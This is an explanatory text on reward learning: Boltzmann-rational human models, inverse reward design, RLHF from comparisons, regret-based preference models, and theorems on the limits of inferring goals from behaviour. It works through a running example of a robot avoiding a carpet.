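Economists and psychologists have long used this formula to model human choices. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the weak assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann formula is the probability distribution that assumes nothing else about the person, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower $\beta$.

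The agent learns from a choice by applying Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior probability for each reward function by the probability that someone with that goal would have made this choice, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### What a detour reveals

Suppose the owner of the robot in the carpet room drives it to the door by remote control and takes the detour. The robot considers two possibilities, that mud on the carpet doesn't matter or that a muddy crossing is as bad as losing 10 points. It initially gives them equal probability and assumes that $\beta = 0.5$.

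| If the carpet | Return of direct route | Return of detour | Probability that the owner takes the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doesn't matter | 16 | 12 | $e^{6} / (e^{6} + e^{8}) \approx 0.12$ |
| matters | 6 | 12 | $e^{6} / (e^{6} + e^{3}) \approx 0.95$ |

The probability that the carpet matters is now $0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12)$, or about 0.89. If the owner takes the detour again on another day, it rises to about 0.98.

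These numbers depend heavily on $\beta$. If the robot models its owner as a careless driver, with $\beta = 0.1$, one detour raises the probability only to 0.62. With $\beta = 2$, the probability exceeds 0.999, because a careful driver would hardly ever lose 4 points by accident.

The robot's inference also depends on which options the owner had. Suppose a chair was blocking the direct route that day. The owner had to take the detour whether or not they cared about the carpet, so the robot's probability that they cared should have stayed at 0.5. A robot that failed to notice the chair would still raise it to 0.89. Jeon and colleagues recognise that implicit options carry this risk. Leaving the options implicit saves people from looking through a long list of alternatives, but the robot has to guess what those alternatives were.

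The robot learns little from one detour about how much the carpet matters. The detour has a probability of 0.95 if the penalty for mud is 10 points and almost 1 if it is 20, so the robot can barely distinguish the two penalties. Some ambiguities remain no matter how much the robot observes.

The sum in the formula is easy to calculate for two routes, but most tasks have far too many trajectories to add up. Practical methods therefore either approximate the sum or find only the reward function that makes the behaviour most likely. Early methods for learning from demonstrations, known as inverse reinforcement learning, looked for a reward function under which the demonstration was at least as good as every alternative. This simpler rule corresponds to a very large $\beta$.

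### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

The other kinds of feedback use the same formula with different options and a different grounding function.

| Feedback | Options | Trajectory that each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Every route the owner could have driven | The route itself |
| Comparison | The two routes shown | The route itself |
| Correction | Every push the owner could have given the robot | The planned route, smoothly bent to pass through the point where the push leaves the robot |
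| Switching off | Press the switch, or do nothing | The route so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned route |
| Reward or punishment | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the owner expected it to do |

A demonstration conveys more than a comparison because the person chooses from more alternatives. Suppose the robot already knows that the carpet matters but doesn't know whether its owner wants it at the door. If the owner compares the two routes and picks the detour, the robot learns nothing about the value of reaching the door, since both routes end there and the 20 points for arriving cancel out. But an owner who drives the detour could have left the robot where it was, for a return of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability that the owner drives the detour is 0.95 if arriving is worth 20 points and 0.02 if it is worth nothing. Corrections, like comparisons, don't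 reveal whether the owner wants the robot at the door, because every bent route still ends there.

Switching the robot off can be stronger evidence than a demonstration. Suppose the owner does this after the robot's first step towards the carpet, and the robot neither gains nor loses points while it is off. Its return is then −1, while carrying on would have earned 16 minus the mud penalty. Switching off was better only if that penalty is more than 17 points. The demonstrated detour implies only that it is more than 4.

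Agents can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid if the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is known. It fails if one false belief, such as thinking that the wheels slip on carpet, shapes all of the owner's feedback.

When Jeon and colleagues let an agent choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also point out that a person's choice of feedback is itself informative. For example, an owner who could have nudged the robot off the carpet but switched it off instead probably thought a nudge wasn't enough.

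### A written reward function as evidence

An agent can treat even a reward function as evidence of the goal, because a person chose to write it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a reward function shows what its designer wants in the environments they had in mind when they wrote it, but may show very little about what they want in other environments.

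Let $\phi(\tau)$ list the features of a trajectory, such as the number of steps on each type of ground, and let the return be a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \phi(\tau)$. The designer's true weights are $w^*$, but they write down $\tilde w$, with a training environment $\tilde M$ in mind. If $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$, then

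$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again. The options are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it produces in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*),$$

where $Z(w^*)$ adds up the numerator over everything the designer could have written. The written weights affect the answer only through $\tilde\phi$, so two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the training environment count as the same evidence.

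In the carpet example, how much the robot can infer from the owner's reward function depends on the environment they wrote it for. Suppose the owner left out a mud penalty when they could have included one of 10. If they wrote the function for a bare hall, both versions would have produced the same behaviour there, so the omission is no evidence and the probability that the carpet matters stays at 0.5. If they wrote it for the carpet room, leaving out the penalty sends the robot across the carpet. With $\beta = 0.5$, they would have left it out with a probability of 0.88 if the carpet doesn't matter and 0.05 if it does, so the probability that the carpet matters falls to about 0.05.

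The agent then has to plan without knowing the true weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample several sets of weights that fit the evidence and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case return across them, because averaging over the possibilities isn't cautious enough. Suppose a muddy crossing is equally likely to carry a penalty of 0 or 6. A robot that averaged would plan for a penalty of 3 and take the direct route, for an expected return of 13 instead of the detour's 12. Under the worst-case method, it would assume a penalty of 6 and take the detour.

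They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer hadn't thought of. The researchers tried four versions:

- In the first, the robot could recognise lava, but the weight the designer had given it was meaningless because the training maps contained none.
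- In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed on every training map. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- In the third, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and a program estimated rewards from 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
- The fourth used the same 50 numbers, but a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types.

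In the first two versions, a robot that took the reward function literally often drove into lava, while a robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided it. The third version gave similar results even though the robot had no feature for lava, because it detected that its evidence didn't determine what such unusual squares were worth. The fourth version was much harder for every method, because the classifier might label lava as the target before the robot could detect anything unusual.

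Caution also makes a robot miss opportunities, since one that avoids unfamiliar squares will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Because rewards are relative, the robot also needs a point of comparison to judge the worst case. The method worked best when the robot compared each option with the typical behaviour from training, but this makes it prefer what it already knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

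In these experiments, the researchers picked the reward functions themselves, in some cases at random, rather than having real designers write them. Booth and colleagues' study of experts partly supports the method's assumption, since many of the experts' reward functions failed only in the harder arrangements of food and water. But the Boltzmann formula treats designers' mistakes as random noise, whereas many of the experts made the same mistake of rating each step without considering the total reward.

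### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Comparisons became the most widely used source for reward learning, largely because of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues. With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $\hat r$ is the reward model, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

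$$\hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

Only the difference between the two sums matters. A clip that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance of being preferred. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in a similar way.

Training involves three processes that run at the same time:

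1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. The person prefers one, calls them equal, or says they can't compare them.
3. The system adjusts the reward model, a neural network, to make the person's answers so far as probable as possible.

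The researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because in the Bradley-Terry model a person almost never picks a much worse clip, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious.

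Contractors read a description of the task in one or two sentences and then made each comparison in three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of *Qbert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, it beat an agent trained on the actual score. Passing other cars by chance is difficult, but the contractors favoured any progress towards it, which gave the agent something to learn from.

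The method is most useful for behaviour that has no score. The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In all the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game took roughly five hours. At the US minimum wage, that work cost about as much as the computing.

The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent then moved on to behaviour those clips didn't cover.

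People also found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. In the robotics tasks, reward models learned much better from comparisons, even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores. In Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

Developers later applied the method to large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person sees a prompt with two or more responses and says which is best. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Some later methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

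### Summed reward or good decisions

Christiano and his colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula in a way that assumes people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They think people also consider where a clip starts and where it leaves the agent.

Suppose the robot is four steps from the door in a bare hall and receives a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for arriving. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip, but the formula predicts that people will be indifferent because the rewards in each clip sum to −2.

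Knox and colleagues' alternative is that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the return lost by comparison with the best available behaviour:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ are the values of the state and of the action if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. When the first clip begins, the robot can expect a return of $20 - 4 = 16$. Two steps forward subtract 2 points and leave 18 still to come, so the regret is 0. Two steps back also subtract 2 points but leave only 14 to come, so the regret is 4. Replacing the sums with the negative regrets gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

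The two models also treat luck differently. If buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet, a clip of somebody buying a winning ticket has a high sum of rewards, but it has the same regret as a clip of somebody buying a losing one. The models agree when chance plays no part and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. The two routes in the carpet room meet these conditions, so the calculations there would be the same under either model.

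To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned the rewards as amounts of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

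Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted the answers, and lower is better. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer clips that improved the van's position. Regret is the better model, but most of what determined individual answers remains unexplained. The losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of about 54% with summed reward and 57% with regret.

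The regret model's advantage for training was greatest with small sets of comparisons, where the reward functions learned with it led to near-optimal driving more often. With roughly 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually still did slightly better. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies that performed worse than random driving.

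This dispute is also relevant to the danger of treating means as ends. If people favour clips that leave the agent in a promising position, but the reward model is built on the assumption that they are adding up rewards, it will learn to reward the agent for being in that position. Christiano and his colleagues noticed something like this in their robotics tasks, where the learned reward functions gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually led to high reward later. They thought it might explain why some agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The same error could explain why the *Montezuma's Revenge* agents stayed at the top of the ladder.

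The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which they may not be able to do in unfamiliar tasks. Under this model, a person's answers depend on their prior knowledge as well as their goal, so an owner who wrongly believes that a door is locked will see walking towards it as a bad decision. The model also requires much more computation, because each change to the reward model changes the best behaviour too. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that worked in their grid worlds but left its extension to deep learning for future work.

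The choice between the two models makes little practical difference in most language model training, because each response counts as a single decision and leaves no later position for people to consider. The choice would matter more if people compared longer stretches of an agent's work.

### Persuading people to fit the model

If the human model doesn't match people, one could try changing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly in the same delivery game. They tried to change how people turned what they wanted into an answer, without changing what they wanted.

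They first displayed the summed reward or the regret next to each clip, without telling people to use it. This can't work in practice, because anyone who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward function. They then tried training people to work out one of the two quantities. The simplest intervention only replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with one asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage people to consider summed reward, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to consider regret.

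| Intervention | When the target was summed reward | When the target was regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the number (about 40 people per group) | Answers fitted better, and reward functions improved | Answers fitted better, and reward functions improved |
| Training (10 per group) | Answers fitted better, but reward functions got worse | Answers fitted better, and reward functions improved |
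| Training in one game, then comparing clips from another (10 per group) | Answers fitted better, and reward functions improved | Answers didn't change, but reward functions improved |
| Changing the question (9 per group) | Answers fitted slightly better, and reward functions improved | No significant change in answers, but reward functions improved |

People can evidently learn to answer in a particular way, but it is less certain that this leads to better reward functions. In one case, the answers fitted the summed-reward model better but the learned reward functions got worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to that model's inherent ambiguities. In another case, the reward functions improved although the answers fitted the model no better than before. The groups were small, and the researchers judged improvement from performance curves without a significance test, so some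 of these differences may be due to chance.

Training people to calculate regret seems to have tired them. Those who then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating than people trained to add up rewards. The regret-trained group may also have had less room to improve, because untrained people already answered roughly as the regret model predicts. In the second game, the regret-trained group's answers fitted the regret model more closely than the other group's answers fitted the summed-reward model.

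The wording of a question can also affect answers in unintended ways. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They wanted people to consider luck as well as the quality of the decisions, but the wording significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, which ignores luck.

In all these experiments, the researchers taught participants the reward function, so the study can't show whether training people in how to answer changes goals of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system, because they want it to learn particular norms. Such people might also take instructions on how to answer as guidance about what they should want.

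### Six kinds of feedback side by side

Comparisons dominate reward learning, but they aren't necessarily the best source. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested them against five alternatives in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. Two of the alternatives were demonstrations and corrections. The others were:

- ratings, which score a clip from 1 to 10;
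- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions;
- descriptive preferences, which say which of two such groups is better.

A program generated all the feedback, using the true reward function and expert agents. For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 examples and used those models to train new agents.

Every kind of feedback was competitive in at least one environment. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were better for a swimming robot. Some of the agents matched the experts in three environments, but in others, such as a four-legged walking task, they fell far short of agents trained on the true reward.

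The researchers then added errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons deteriorated more than those trained on descriptions. Yet moderate errors sometimes led to better agents, especially with corrective feedback. The researchers suspect that errors mostly affected nearly equal pairs, which made the reward model learn mainly from the clearer differences.

A reward model that closely matched the true reward function didn't reliably produce a good agent. In the four-legged task, the reward model matched closely but the agents performed poorly, while a simulated humanoid approached expert performance with a reward model that matched much less closely. Evaluating a reward model therefore requires training an agent on it and observing the agent's behavior, not just checking the model against examples.

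Averaging the reward models from all six kinds of feedback worked about as well as the best single kind for one running robot. For a walking robot, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, and sometimes did worse.

Descriptions may have succeeded largely because the feedback was simulated. The program scored each group of situations by averaging their true rewards, which gave the reward model almost direct access to the right answer. A person would have to work out what the situations in a group had in common before scoring them. The study also gave each kind of feedback the same number of examples, although 10,000 demonstrations would take people far longer than 10,000 comparisons. Its results therefore don't show which kind of feedback would communicate most per hour of a person's time.

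## What human behaviour leaves undetermined

When the owner drove the muddy robot round the carpet, the robot considered only whether the owner cared about mud. But the owner may not care about mud and may wrongly believe that crossing the carpet takes ten extra steps, which would explain the detour equally well.

| Explanation | Direct route, as the owner sees it | Detour | Probability of the detour ($\beta = 0.5$) |
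| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mud costs 10 points | $20 - 4 - 10 = 6$ | 12 | 0.95 |
| Mud costs nothing, but the owner expects 14 steps | $20 - 14 = 6$ | 12 | 0.95 |

Each detour is equally probable under both explanations, so observing a thousand detours would not change the odds between them. The robot still needs to know which explanation is true, because an owner who is only wrong about the distance would be better off if the robot crossed the carpet.

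Washing the wheels would help distinguish the two explanations. An owner who cares about mud then has no reason to avoid the carpet, and takes the direct route with probability 0.88. An owner who thinks the carpet is slow still takes the detour with probability 0.95. If the two explanations started out equally likely, one direct drive raises the probability that the owner cares about mud to 0.95, while one detour lowers it to 0.11.

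But perhaps the owner thinks carpet slows only muddy wheels. That belief also predicts a direct drive on clean wheels, so the robot would need another test, such as letting the owner watch a muddy crossing and count the steps. A goal is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Each test in the carpet room removes some explanations, but it isn't obvious that any number of tests would leave only one.

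### Splitting a policy into a goal and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no number of behavioural tests would be enough to infer a person's preferences. They assume the agent already knows the person's policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't add anything. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

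Their first result is that any reward function $R$ can explain any policy $\pi$, because $R$ can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces $\pi$.

This leaves the agent badly exposed. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever policy the agent adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

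Since every reward function fits the evidence, the agent can't rule that one out.

This alone isn't very surprising, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The second result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be.

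| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about an owner who takes the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | They want nothing and would drive this way regardless |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | They want to make exactly these moves, and do so perfectly |
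| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | They hate exactly these moves, and always choose the worst |

The proof compares program lengths. For any pair that explains $\pi$, running the planner on the reward function generates $\pi$, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. But given a program for $\pi$, a few more lines are enough to write any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are within a few lines of the simplest possible explanation.

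A fourth construction starts from the true pair $(p, R)$. Let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then plans as $p$ would. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ explains the behaviour as well as the true pair does. It adds only two minus signs, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell a person's goal from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A pair that people would accept has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wanted. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records what people paid but not what they should have paid. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake.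 American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

The problem with minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the true pair were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

### What an agent has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions. These concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and the agent can't get them from observation alone. The two authors see this as a case of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

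Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. They exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, since inventing the special language would require already knowing the true pair.

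A better objection is that even a small difference in simplicity may matter. Under a common version of the simplicity rule, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only 10 bits makes one explanation about a thousand times more probable than another. But this would favour the true goal only if the true pair of planner and goal were the shorter one, which isn't guaranteed, because a planner that minimises a score is as easy to write as one that maximises it.

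People often work out what others want and agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. On this view, an agent could do the same only if somebody gives it those assumptions or it acquires them in some other way.

The theorem also covers what people say, because speech is behaviour. An anti-greedy owner who says "I hate mud" loves mud, so taking people at their word requires the very reasonable assumption that they usually mean it. The theorem applies only to what a person does, so it doesn't cover evidence about how the brain produces that behaviour. A brain scan might show that the owner's decisions rely on an estimate of distance and not on any thought of mud, but somebody would still have to decide which process in the brain counts as wanting something.

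Two modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the indifferent and anti-greedy explanations are wrong, and so is the reversed version of the true pair. If people care about outcomes rather than particular joystick movements, the greedy explanation is wrong too. But the owner who is mistaken about the distance satisfies both assumptions, because they care about outcomes and pursue them competently despite having one fact wrong. Choosing between ordinary explanations is therefore harder than ruling out absurd ones.

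In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, republished on the Alignment Forum in 2018, Paul Christiano imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks nobody knows how, in general, to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. People make mistakes, so the agent needs a model of those mistakes. More data can't supply that model, because the table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

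The usual model of human behaviour treats mistakes as random noise. If a person makes the same mistake every time, an agent using this model will conclude that the mistake is what they want. Such an agent can imitate people but can't reliably do better than them, since that requires knowing where they go wrong. How much this matters depends on the agent's job. A robot that only has to drive like its owner can copy the owner's usual detour without knowing the reason for it, but a robot that has to plan better routes needs to know whether the detour is a mistake.

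### When the ambiguity is harmless

In practice, designers choose a human model in advance, which fixes the planner and leaves only the reward function to infer. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common models. The first assumes the person always takes a best action. The second is the Boltzmann-rational model. The third, called maximal causal entropy, assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

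Some differences between reward functions don't show up in behaviour, even with the right model and the complete policy. One is potential-based shaping, which adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state. Another, which Skalse and Abate call redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if half of all carpet crossings leave mud, a penalty of 10 for each muddy crossing has the same average as a penalty of 5 for every crossing.

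| Human model | Changes to the reward function that it can't detect | Does the learned reward function rank policies correctly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes a best action | Any change that leaves the best actions the same | Not always |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential-based shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Maximal causal entropy | Potential-based shaping and redistribution | Yes |

The last column follows from the theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Under the last two models, reward functions that produce the same behaviour always meet this condition, so the ambiguity doesn't affect how policies are ranked.

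The first model can fail to distinguish reward functions that differ in important ways. If the owner always takes the detour, the penalty for mud could be 5 points or 500. A robot that can't take the detour might have to choose between the muddy direct route and a clean route of 15 steps, which has a return of 5. The direct route is better if the penalty is 5, with a return of 11, but far worse if the penalty is 500, so the robot would need to know the size of the penalty to choose correctly.

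This result also explains why people's mistakes can be useful. If a person takes the second-best action more often than the worst one, their mistakes reveal how they rank the actions they usually avoid.

The guarantees for the last two models hold only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the owner fits the robot with a mudguard that works perfectly. If the robot has learned a penalty of 10 for each muddy crossing, the direct route now has a return of 16, so the robot takes it. If it has learned a penalty of 5 for every crossing, the direct route has a return of 11, so it keeps taking the detour, which has a return of 12. Nobody could have distinguished the two reward functions from behaviour before the mudguard was fitted.

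*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey by two economists, describes an experiment in which this problem was severe. Researchers used demonstrations to train a simulated four-legged creature to walk, then disabled two of its legs. A method whose learned reward depended on how the original body moved failed completely. A second method tried to separate the reward for walking from a potential function that captured facts about the environment. With that reward, the creature learned to crawl. The proof that this separation works assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state.

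### How small errors become large ones

The analysis so far assumes that the human model is correct. People are more complicated than any of the three models, so Skalse and Abate also ask how much error each model can tolerate. They measure the distance between two reward functions after removing differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the reverse order, and they regard 0.5 as very large.

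For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, a wrong model is safe exactly when the real person behaves as a model person with a slightly different goal would. Random-looking slips that the model already accounts for meet this condition, but there is no reason to expect most human biases to.

Some errors in the model's parameters can be arbitrarily small and still remove any guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5. One such parameter is the discount factor. Take an owner whose discount factor is 0.9, and a robot that assumes it is 0.91. The robot considers adding a shaping term that gives 910 points for entering the charging dock and takes away 1,000 on the next step, when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.91, these cancel:

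$$910 - 0.91 \times 1000 = 0.$$

The robot therefore treats reward functions with and without the term as equivalent, and could settle on either. But for the owner, the term is worth $910 - 0.9 \times 1000 = 10$ points per visit. The robot may then conclude that its owner strongly values visiting the dock. The owner's behaviour doesn't limit the size of this error, which would be 10,000 points per visit if the amounts were a thousand times larger.

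This worry is realistic because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary considerably. There is also extensive evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor.

A similar theorem covers errors about the transition function. The owner who thinks the carpet takes ten extra steps is planning with a different transition function from the one the robot assumes. That error is large, but Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny one removes the guarantee.

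The Boltzmann-rational model does tolerate errors in $\beta$ when data is unlimited, even though changing $\beta$ had a large effect on what the robot inferred from a single detour. With unlimited data, the wrong $\beta$ only multiplies the whole reward function by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This holds only if the robot is free to rescale the whole reward function. If it already knows that the penalty for each step is exactly 1 point, and assumes $\beta = 1$ when the truth is 0.5, it will infer a mud penalty of 7 instead of 10.

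A further theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy itself. For any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function, two people can behave almost identically while having nearly opposite goals. If one owner prefers the direct route by 0.01 points and another prefers the detour by the same amount, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the first takes the direct route 50.1% of the time and the second 49.9%.

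The distance measure doesn't account for how much is at stake, so it counts the difference between the two owners as a complete reversal even if neither cares much and a mistake would do them little harm. But behaviour alone doesn't show whether a person is indifferent or just unreliable. An owner who prefers the direct route by 5 points and chooses very erratically, with $\beta = 0.001$, also takes it 50.1% of the time.

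These theorems describe possible failures rather than typical ones. Nothing in particular would lead an algorithm to choose the reward function with the enormous bonus for visiting the dock, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions, although the restricted set must still contain the true one. They also suggest replacing the guarantee with a probabilistic one.

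The experimental evidence is more mixed. Skalse and Abate (2024) review it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and report that wrong human models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate reduces these errors. An agent can also try to learn the human model from data. Researchers who did this in 2019, learning the model and the reward function in separate steps, ran into significant practical difficulties.

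Reward inference has also worked at a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. This case is favourable because the system recommends the kind of routes it learned from, so many of the ambiguities don't affect its recommendations.

### The same problem in economics

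Economists in a field called dynamic discrete choice have been inferring people's goals from their behaviour for decades, to predict how they would respond to policies that nobody has tried. One study inferred what Danish car owners want, then used the result to predict the effects of lowering Denmark's very high tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel.

Rawat and Rust show that this field and reward learning arrived at nearly the same mathematics from different starting points. In the economists' model, the person always makes the best choice given influences that the observer can't see, such as being in a hurry. If these influences follow a particular probability distribution, the person's choices look random to the observer and fit the same formula as the maximal causal entropy model. So an apparent mistake may be a sensible response to something the robot doesn't know about.

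Economists also ran into the same ambiguity. For two actions $a$ and $a'$ in the same state, and with the scale of the hidden influences set to 1,

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s, a) - Q(s, a').$$

Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another, but not how good either is. It also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the rewards the person expects later. With ten states and two actions, Rawat and Rust's formulas give 10 numbers for the policy and 211 for the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor.

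Their simplest example of a wrong answer is the reward function $\hat r(s, a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which gives a higher reward to actions the person takes more often. It explains the behaviour perfectly, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation does, but it can make wrong predictions when the environment changes.

Economists deal with this by stating their assumptions. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people have correct beliefs about the consequences of their actions. They may also treat the discount factor as known and fix the reward for one action in every state. In a study of people who read serialised fiction online, the researchers assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of 0, which let them work out the reward for reading on.

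These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the robot's conclusions depend heavily on them. In the carpet room, assuming rational expectations would rule out the possibility that the owner is mistaken about the distance. The robot would then conclude that its owner minds about mud, which would be wrong if the owner was mistaken. Rawat and Rust warn that an incorrect assumption about a fixed reward can still fit the behaviour perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the assumption is correct.

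An economist who knows what people want can instead infer what they believe. One study assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their choice of serves to estimate how likely they thought each serve was to succeed. The robot could infer its owner's beliefs in the same way if it already knew that the owner didn't mind mud.

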